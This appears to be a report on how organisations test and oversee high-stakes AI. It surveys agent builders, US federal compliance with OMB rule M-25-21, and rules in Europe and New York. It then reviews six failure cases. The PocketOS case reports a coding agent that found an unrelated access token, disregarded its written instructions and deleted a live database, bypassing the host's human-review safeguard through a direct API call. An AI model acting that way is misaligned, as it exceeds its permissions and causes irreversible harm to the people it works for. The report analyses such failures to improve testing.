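Human checking in this survey also includes both testing and supervision. An expert who marks an agent's answers during development is testing it, while an engineer who approves each action of a live agent is supervising it and learns about one case at a time. Supervision can limit the damage from a poorly tested agent, and many teams add further limits. About two-thirds of the agents in the survey take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Some can read a company's live systems but not change them, and about half serve the company's own employees,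 who can more easily spot and report a mistake.

For a high-stakes decision, those limits may protect people better than a weak benchmark would. But they work only if the reviewer notices the errors, and the radiologists who gained nothing from an AI system's help show that skilled people do not always combine their judgement well with a machine's. Few teams seem to measure how often their reviewers catch mistakes. They could do this with little effort by adding known errors to the queue, much as DWP mixes control cases into the requests its staff review.

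Pan and colleagues report that the teams they interviewed put output quality ahead of security and relied on restrictions such as read-only access to keep the agent secure. Yet 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. Read-only access would stop a hijacked agent from changing this data, but the agent might still reveal it.

Testing in practice is probably worse than the sample suggests, because the interviewers sought out successful deployments and a team with an embarrassing testing record has good reason to decline an interview. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

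A second survey found similar habits at 27 companies that sell AI products. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 had low confidence that model updates improved their products. At 19, developers did the testing as a side task, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging the product. Many of the researchers work at MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, so the sample may lean towards young companies, which seldom have a separate testing team. The sample is also small, so each company moves the result by almost four percentage points.

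Doubts about updates are reasonable when the surrounding software can matter as much as the model. Lu and colleagues built a benchmark of 94 tasks from the work of seven companies and ran it on several commercial agent products. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in one product and 53 in another. Scores averaged 30 on human resources tasks and 62 on technology research. Newer models would score higher, but a deployer would still need to repeat its tests if it moved the same model to different software.

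### A federal rule with a deadline

Answering surveys of this kind is voluntary, but US federal agencies have been required to report on testing since April 2025. In memorandum M-25-21, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave them 365 days to put safeguards around "high-impact" AI. The definition, which AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) reproduces in full, covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health, safety, or access to credit, insurance, employment and government services. Such decisions are close to what we have called high-stakes organisational decisions.

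Agencies must test such a system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results they expect in the real world. If they cannot see the code, model or data, OMB accepts behavioural testing, in which they query the system and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and receive the results. The testing clause sets no minimum number of cases or maximum error rate and does not require an adversarial test, so the benefits agency's 1,000 claims could well satisfy it.

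The other safeguards include an assessment of the system's effects, a review by someone who did not develop it, monitoring, staff training, and a way to appeal. An agency that had not put the safeguards in place by 3 April 2026 had to stop using the system. A pilot is exempt if it is small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer. That officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work.

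Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 AI uses in federal agencies' annual lists for 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Agencies designated 445 of them as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

An independent register, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, breaks the 445 down by safeguard:

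| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The register lists testing as complete for one high-impact system in ten, but the true proportion is probably higher. A blank field may mean that nobody tested the system or that nobody filled in the form. The 445 also include systems still in development, which agencies are not yet required to have tested. The register draws on OMB's combined file for 2025, which may omit later changes that agencies made on their own websites.

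An earlier record is another reason not to read blanks as failures. According to *AI in Action*, a summary on the federal chief information officers' website, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of their riskiest uses by December 2024, under the previous administration's version of the rule. A year later, the table shows completed assessments for 8%. The two groups of systems differ somewhat, but it seems unlikely that agencies abandoned that much work. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped to write the earlier policy, told FedScoop that some agencies had published more detail in 2024 (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). She added that the missing information made her much less confident that agencies were taking care.

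### What happened at the deadline

When the deadline passed, reporters at FedScoop, a news site on government technology, contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their published lists. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a wide range of results:

| Agency | Position shortly after 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 deployed high-impact systems; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
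| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact system |
| NASA | Reported compliance, but listed monitoring as in progress and independent review as not completed |
| State | Retired one system; had some of the safeguards for its two others |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact system |
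| Energy | Reclassified two systems as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Published a list without risk levels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update and did not reply |

Veterans Affairs shows the strongest signs of catching up. It runs almost half of the high-impact systems, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations, and it gave an account of every one in use. But these accounts are the department's own, and outsiders cannot see how many cases it used or how many errors it found. NASA's entry shows that what an agency's spokesperson says can differ from its records.

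Two of the agencies that published nothing, Justice and Homeland Security, account for 169 of the 445 high-impact systems, many of them in law enforcement. Their use of AI is also growing quickly. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the FBI, which is part of Justice, listed 50 uses in 2025, up from 19 a year earlier. Nine of the FBI's law enforcement uses were high-impact.

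Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. The update filled in most of the missing fields, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found several entries that no longer listed safeguards. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity-checking app for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and removed the safeguard information it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a system for reading licence plates back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the rule, although the system had been in operation since September 2025.

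ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One had scored people in immigration proceedings since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. The other screened job applicants' CVs and had been in use only since January 2026. The entry would be the same whether a tool failed a test, lacked a safeguard or was dropped because of an unrelated change of policy, so we cannot credit the rule with either decision. If ICE gave up these tools because it could not show that they were safe, such withdrawals may be the rule's most useful effect.

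### Systems that agencies rule out

An agency can also avoid the testing duty by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, and an official who disagrees must explain why in writing. In the 2025 lists, agencies ruled out 110 systems this way, about one for every four they accepted as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the usual reason was that the output did not serve as a "principal basis" for a decision. She called that definition extremely narrow.

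Homeland Security used this argument for ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir. According to FedScoop, the department said the tool's outputs were limited to standardised address data and were not a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect individuals. Brookings compared the 2024 and 2025 lists and found that 32 uses had lost their high-risk status and eight had gained it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at Justice, including software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. But 175 uses kept their high-risk status, so most agencies did not use the rule change to relabel everything.

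In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision. Agencies then don't have to carry out the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and monitoring required for high-impact AI.

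OPM has a point that agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact, even using it to draft a job advertisement. Its argument is weaker for evaluating applicants. An official with 500 applications and a ranked list may study the top 20 carefully and never open the other 480. The review justifies the choice among the 20, but the ranking alone ruled out the rest. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, raised a similar objection, telling FedScoop that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still not be subject to the safeguards.

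The same reasoning would exempt the benefits agency's fraud model, because an officer reviews each of the 25,000 flagged claims and one could argue that this review is the basis of every refusal. But the model alone determines which payments stop while people wait for review, and 17,500 of those people are honest.

A case at the Small Business Administration came to light in September 2026. The agency was piloting a $300,000 system from Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers told the agency's inspector general that the system was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and found that the pilot was missing from the agency's public list and that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). In April, the agency had been among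 those reporting no high-impact uses. It has accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. Nobody knows how many similar systems are missing from the lists of agencies that have not been inspected in this way.

### Rules in Europe, in banking and in New York

The European Union's AI Act will require more specific testing, but later than planned. Before selling a high-risk system, providers will have to test it against measures and thresholds that they set in advance and that suit its intended purpose. They will also have to achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy, and make the system robust against errors and attacks. Setting the threshold first improves on the American rule because it stops providers from deciding what counts as good enough after seeing the result. However, the Act does not fix the threshold, so a provider could still choose an easy one.

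The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover. Until the duties begin, there will be no compliance record to examine. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, attributes the delay partly to the slow arrival of technical standards. A system already on the market in December 2027 will be exempt from the duties unless someone substantially modifies it later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore buy a scoring model in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without the tests that a model sold a month later would need.

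US banks have worked under stricter expectations for much longer. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk that called for people independent of a model's developers to validate it by examining its design, monitoring it in use and comparing its forecasts with what happened. That comparison directly measures predictive validity, which few hospitals or agencies have attempted. But supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many banks validate their models well, or whether they validate language models as strictly as credit scores.

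New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. The law does not require anyone to test whether the tool picks people who can do the job, or how easily hidden text in a CV can manipulate its results.

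Enforcement has been weak. City officials checked 32 companies and found one problem. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors reported that they had found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Even with perfect inspections, untested tools would be hard to count, because the law applies only to those that substantially assist or replace human judgement. A company with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may not use such a tool at all.

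### Where testing keeps pace

The evidence of catching up is strongest for hospitals, at least in the number of models they check. But their survey answers date from April to September 2024 and are about models that produce a score. A hospital that has since added an agent to handle insurance approvals may have a good routine for testing its sepsis model but no routine for testing the agent.

Among agent builders, formal testing lags behind deployment, and human supervision partly makes up for it. Relying on supervision will become harder as agents take on longer tasks, because they will take more steps that no person checks and that only testing could have covered.

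Veterans Affairs has documented its medical systems, but the number of federal law enforcement uses has grown faster than the public evidence of testing. The deadline made agencies look at the systems they were running, and some switched systems off. It also gave them a reason to avoid classifying a system as high-impact.

No published figures show whether banks, insurers and most private employers test their systems adequately. Banks may well test more thoroughly than anyone else, since their supervisors have long asked them to. Applicants refused a loan or a job cannot find out how well the system was tested.

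## Case reports of failures and what they cost

Outsiders often learn how an organisation tested a system only after something has gone wrong, through an inquiry, a lawsuit or the company's own account. Six well-known cases show what such records can reveal about how a system was tested, how it failed, whether a feasible test would have exposed the failure, and who bore the consequences.

### Two Dutch benefits models

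From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past applications to score claims for childcare benefit. Officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores but did not see why those claims had scored high. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related uses of nationality data.

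If officials found a small mistake during a review, such as a missing signature, they often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. They also classed many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from a normal repayment plan. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020 under the title *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month.

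No evidence has emerged that the tax authority compared the model's treatment of different groups before using it. It had the data to check whether flags on foreign applicants were correct as often as flags on Dutch applicants, much as DWP later did for its advances model. The central fault was even easier to find, because nationality was on the list of inputs.

But the harsh repayment rule came from the law and from how officials and courts interpreted it, so no test of the model would have revealed it. Fraud teams also reached many families without using the model, for example by investigating everyone who used a particular childminding agency. The model was therefore not the only cause of the harm.

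Amsterdam tried to avoid such a scandal with Smart Check, a model that scored applications for welfare payments. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose scores people could trace back to individual inputs. When they tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged foreign applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers then gave some training cases more weight than others, and the difference shrank.

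In 2023 the city ran a pilot of about three months on roughly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in a different form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Some of the differences between groups may have been due to chance, since only a minority of the applications were flagged. But the model was also no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that needed investigation, so the city no longer had a benefit to set against the risk of bias. It abandoned the project after spending about €500,000.

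Amsterdam's testing worked, even though the model failed. The test on past cases gave a misleading result about bias, but the pilot corrected that result before the model had scored a full year's applications.

### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses directly from owners in 2018, planning to repair them lightly and resell them within months. It used a pricing model to help set its offers. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and write down the value of its houses by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce, or some 2,000 jobs. The home-buying business lost $881 million that year.

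Zillow had tested its public price estimates extensively. In 2021 it reported that half of its estimates for houses on the market were within about 2% of the eventual sale price, and half of those for other houses were within about 7%. These figures compared estimates with sales at around the same time, but a company that buys a house in June and sells it in November has to forecast the November price. In 2021, price growth slowed after Zillow had raised its offers.

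A company can lose money this way even if its model has no average error, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose the model values half of all houses 5% too high and half 5% too low, so that a held-out test on all houses would show an average error of zero. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, three-quarters of the houses the company buys are overpriced. It overpays by an average of 2.5%, or about $10,000 on a $400,000 house.

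Zillow could have measured both problems on its own purchases by comparing each house's forecast resale price with its actual sale price. But it bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, so it was buying houses much faster than it was learning their resale prices. Slower expansion would have limited the forecasting errors to fewer houses, though it would not have prevented them. Zillow's rival Opendoor made similar purchases and stayed in business, which suggests that how fast Zillow chose to buy mattered as well as its model.

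Shareholders and employees bore most of the cost. Many of the people who sold to Zillow gained, because it had paid them too much.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the public insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate what care patients will need after leaving hospital. Families of patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool in place of doctors to cut off payment for stays in nursing facilities.

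UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps staff and patients plan. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. If they can't establish that a service is medically necessary, they pass the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

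No court has ruled on which account is true. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In its March *Order* (2026) on the disclosure of evidence, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota deferred the question of whether the tool determines coverage.

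That order also mentions a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The judge cited the report to explain why older documents were relevant, not as a finding against the company. The increase could have come from the tool, new instructions to staff or a change in the patients, and the rate alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

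The best-known number in the case, a 90% error rate for the tool, is also an allegation. The complaint bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and adds that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If the insurer denied 100,000 claims, and patients appealed 200 of the denials and won 180, nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients with the strongest cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% may be far too high for the rest. This is a form of the selective labels problem, and it leaves the true error rate almost entirely unknown.

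UnitedHealth has not published tests of nH Predict, but some records may come out through the lawsuit. The court ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce its internal AI Review Board's records on the tool. It does not have to disclose the data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs may see the results of earlier tests without being able to repeat them.

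To test whether the tool influences physicians' decisions, the company could give them closed cases, some with the real prediction, some with a prediction altered by several days, and some with none. If their decisions changed with the altered predictions, the tool would be influencing denials even though a physician signed every one. A test of accuracy would not show this, because a doctor can defer to a good prediction as easily as to a bad one.

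The parties were still gathering evidence in September 2026. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has accepted. The families objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave to Amend Pleading* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. At a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the change and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026). Georgetown Law's case tracker lists an amended answer from the company on 4 September and another scheduling order on 18 September.

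### A live database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for trying out changes, when it found that a login did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

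The agent searched for an access token, a piece of text that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. The agent used it to send a single delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups from view. The newest other copy Crane could restore was three months old.

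The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, so early accounts of a permanent loss were wrong. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

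Crane blames Cursor for an agent that ignored written instructions, and Railway for a token with unlimited powers. Railway's account differs on the second point. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens limited to a single project and that this one had the widest access available, but concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

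Crane also published the agent's explanation, which listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain an error will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab writes that Railway continuously tests its own agent against real cases, and that the agent must submit destructive actions for human review. But Cursor's agent bypassed those protections by calling the older API directly, as any program with the token could have done.

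The failure mode was already known. Eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command, without an AI agent, and lost live data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that deletions through the website could be undone for 48 hours but that the API skipped this safeguard, as Railway had warned in its documentation. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API only after the PocketOS incident (Railway, 2026, *Undoable volume deletes*).

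Testing the agent's behaviour would have been an inefficient way to find this problem, because catching a deletion that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 test tasks by the rule of three. PocketOS could have run two tests that don't require predicting what the agent will do. It could have used the token to delete an empty volume in a test project, which would have shown what the token allowed. It could also have practised restoring its data without Railway's help, and would have discovered that its newest independent copy was three months old.

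### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the sequence from the company's incident report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloads a tampered developer tool. Binance replaces the computer and resets the engineer's credentials, but the attackers have learned who works on the wallets. |
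| September | A fake employer interviews a second engineer, who downloads a "coding test" containing malware. |
| 20 October | The attackers use that engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers. |
| 29 October | Using stolen credentials, they run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. In four minutes they take 233.46 million units of the currency XRP, then move on to others. |

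People disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, treats AI as central to the hack. Vibe coding means letting an AI system write a program with little human checking. But Landymore's own account only weakly supports the headline. The first engineer wanted to install an AI coding tool, but clicked on a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. People fell for fake downloads long before AI coding tools existed.

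Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes a narrower view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He thinks the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI tool. The other steps relied on a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, and "none of it required a model". Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has some interest in drawing attention to fake interviews.

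The sequence of events supports Segal more than Landymore. The tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others nine days before the theft, and stolen credentials then gave them access to the money. Constantin opens by saying that the attackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets, which is more than the steps listed afterwards show. The tool could still have been decisive if the attackers had no other way to reach the two developers. None of these reports explains exactly what the tool did, or whether the attackers used prompt injection or gave it orders from the engineer's account.

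They also do not describe any earlier tests of the tool. Testers could have assumed that an attacker already controlled one engineer's laptop and checked what else the attacker could reach, including through the AI tool. Security teams commonly run such exercises. One might have exposed the excessive permissions even if the AI tool was not the easiest way to reach them. Trying to make the tool give harmful answers would probably have missed the problem, because the tool may simply have done what an engineer with those permissions could ask it to do.

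Binance promised to cover all customer losses. It had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Constantin reports that about $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. Even if Binance recovers all of that, it will have lost about $3.5 billion.

### How the costs spread

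The Dutch parents did not know that a model had selected them, and the officials reviewing their claims could not tell them why. A nursing home patient who receives a denial may be too ill to appeal. When people cannot see or contest an error, the organisation does not receive the complaints that might have alerted it. At the car rental firms, by contrast, a missing booking was obvious as soon as the customer reached the counter. The harm was serious but short, and nobody needed an inquiry to establish it.

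Organisations usually discover their own losses sooner than harm to others, because those losses appear in their accounts. Zillow was losing its own money, so it had strong reasons to look for the error, and it closed its programme within months of overpaying. A benefits office that wrongly stops payments may save money at first, so its accounts can make a harmful model look successful.

The cost of correcting errors grows with the number of decisions already made. Suppose the benefits agency, which holds 25,000 payments a year, finds that a faulty update has made its flags unreliable. It cannot tell which flags were wrong, so it has to reopen every case flagged since the update. At £200 per case, this costs about £420,000 if the agency finds the fault after a month and £25 million if it finds it after five years. Compensation adds to this cost. By then, some families will have fallen into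 debt or lost their homes, which a late payment cannot undo.

The Dutch government offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. With more than 40,000 recognised parents, these payments alone come to over €1.2 billion, several hundred times the fine from the data protection authority. Taxpayers, who had no part in the decisions, are paying this compensation. Amsterdam stopped after about 1,600 applications, so it had few decisions to correct.

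Legal liability depends on more than whether the system was accurate. The remaining nH Predict claims concern a promise that people would make the decisions. UnitedHealth could win or lose depending on what its physicians did, however accurate the tool's predictions were. An organisation that tests only a model's accuracy therefore leaves part of its legal risk untested. In the PocketOS case, it is unclear who would be liable. Four companies had a part in the deletion: the maker of the agent, the maker of the model, the host and PocketOS itself. Crane has consulted lawyers but leaves open whether the model maker is responsible.

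### Why insurers exclude AI

Insurers have started to limit their share of these costs. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's exclusion is for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes, and it applies to claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions.

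Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims from the public. One version removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, and a narrower one removes it only for harms such as defamation. Insurers can choose whether to use the exclusions, so the filings do not show how many businesses have lost cover.

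Part of the explanation is that insurers set premiums by estimating how often claims will occur and how much they will cost, and AI systems have a short and patchy record of losses. The insurer Mosaic told the Financial Times that the outputs of language models were too much of a black box. But better tests of each system would not remove the problem, because many businesses use the same few models and could suffer losses at the same time.

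If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million loss in a year, it expects ten losses, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will have more than 20 in only about one year in 600, and it can set aside enough money for such a year. If all the customers use the same model, which fails for everyone at once or for nobody, the expected loss is still $10 million, but in one year in 1,000 the insurer owes $10 billion. It may refuse to sell the policy even if it knows the failure rate exactly. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake.

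Insurers also have ordinary commercial reasons to act. Older policies do not mention AI, so a court might rule that they cover it even though the insurer never charged for the risk. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks, and many responded by excluding them from general policies and selling separate cover.

A small market for separate AI insurance already exists. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Armilla tests the product first and uses the result as a baseline, so cover can depend on a drop from, for example, 95% correct answers to 85%. This suggests that testing can make some AI risks insurable, especially gradual declines in one company's product, while failures shared across many companies remain much harder to cover.

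### Limits of the six cases

None of the six cases gives a failure rate. The PocketOS deletion could be one disaster in a thousand similar tasks or one in a hundred million, and Crane's account would read the same. Reporters rarely cover tasks that a coding agent completes without incident. They also prefer large losses and dramatic details, so slow and modest harms probably go unreported more often than a theft of $6.3 billion.

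Most of the details also come from people with something to gain or lose. Crane was an angry customer, Abdelwahab works for the company Crane blames, and Binance investigated itself. In the nH Predict case, both sides are trying to win a lawsuit. Independent investigators have examined the Dutch cases much more thoroughly, partly because public bodies have to answer to parliaments, councils and data protection authorities.

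Before a failure, an organisation faces a long list of things that might go wrong and has time to test only some of them, so the missing test looks more obvious in hindsight than it did then. A fairer standard is whether someone already knew of the failure mode, or a similar one, and could have tested for it with little effort. The Railway case clearly meets that standard, since another customer had already lost data in the same way. The Binance case is harder to judge because, although the danger of broad permissions was well known, Segal believes that no earlier large incident on public record had involved attackers using a victim's own AI tools.

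The table applies that standard in its fourth column.

| Case | What the organisation tested | What went wrong | Would a feasible test have shown it? | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | No comparison of groups before deployment has come to light | Model used nationality to select claims; officials then demanded harsh repayments | Yes for the use of nationality; no for the repayment rule | Families, then taxpayers |
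| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Accuracy and bias on past cases, then a live pilot | Bias returned in a different form; no gain over caseworkers | Yes, the pilot showed it | The city, about €500,000; some wrongly flagged applicants |
| Zillow | Estimates against sale prices at around the same time | Overpaid for houses as price growth slowed | Partly, by waiting for resale results before expanding | Shareholders and about 2,000 employees |
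| nH Predict | Not public | Alleged: tool replaced physicians' decisions. No finding yet | Yes, if the allegation is true, by varying the predictions shown to physicians | Alleged: patients and their families |
| PocketOS | Railway tested its own agent; no known test of the token or of restoring data | Another company's agent deleted live data through an API with no undo | Yes, by trying the token on an empty volume | PocketOS and car rental firms |
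| Binance | No test of the AI tool described in press accounts | Attackers used stolen access and an internal AI tool to reach wallet developers | Probably for the permissions; unclear for the tool | Mainly Binance, about $6.3 billion before recoveries |

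## Four views on what should follow

In most of the six cases, a fairly simple test could have exposed at least part of the problem before it did much harm, so one view is that organisations should test better. Others doubt that testing outputs is enough to justify high-stakes use, want evaluation to continue after deployment, or would keep some decisions away from predictive models altogether. These views overlap, and several of their defenders hold more than one.

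### Better testing can be enough for most uses

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* treats poor testing as a problem that governments and companies can fix. It recommends combining standard tests with ones suited to local languages and uses, and training qualified examiners. It also recommends fitting tests to each organisation's role, so that a deployer does not merely repeat the developer's tests. Shared standards would spare companies from paying for different tests in every country.

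Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) likewise calls reliable testing the foundation for decisions about how to release and use AI. Microsoft wants companies, independent assessors and governments to test AI, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. For the most advanced models, it would require government testing before release.

The case for this approach is that an organisation can often judge a system's answers without knowing how it produced them. The benefits agency could pay investigators to establish the truth about 30,000 claims, compare errors between groups, repeat the test whenever payroll software changes, and hire people to attack the model. The agency would then probably know more about the model's mistakes than about its own officers' mistakes.

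*The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, supports part of this case. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains reach each decision. They rely on exams, supervised practice, records of results and the power to withdraw permission. Requiring an explanation of a model's internals before deployment therefore holds models to a standard that societies have not applied to human experts.

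Still, the paper calls behavioural evidence, such as passing tests, necessary but not sufficient. It sets six conditions for each use of a system: a defined scope, outputs that someone can check independently, monitoring, a named party who is responsible, a route of appeal, and advance rules for withdrawing the system. Each condition scores 0 or 1, and the lowest score determines whether the system can be deployed. If the benefits agency met every condition except monitoring, its average score would be 83%, but it could not deploy the model.

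Applied strictly, that rule would keep many AI devices authorised by the FDA out of hospitals, including any that work better than the care they would replace. The paper cites a review that found a prospective study for monitoring after release in the documents of only 62 of 692 such devices.

Critics of relying on tests point out that a system can help with one task and do harm on another that looks similar. In a field experiment that *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites, consultants with AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem. Defenders of testing can reply that an organisation should approve a system only for the tasks it has tested, and test again when those tasks change. That is a good answer for a fraud model that reads fixed fields but a weaker one for an agent that reads letters, because nobody can list in advance what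 people will write. The OECD roadmap recommends testing throughout a system's life, so it does not defend a single round of tests before release.

### High stakes need evidence beyond behaviour

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue for giving auditors deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs have to find failures largely by trial and error. Auditors who also have the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most, and so search for attacks more efficiently. They can also retrain a copy to see whether an ability the model seems to lack is only hidden. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

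For most organisations, those documents may matter more than the model's weights. They would have been enough to show that the Dutch childcare model used nationality and the American health model used cost.

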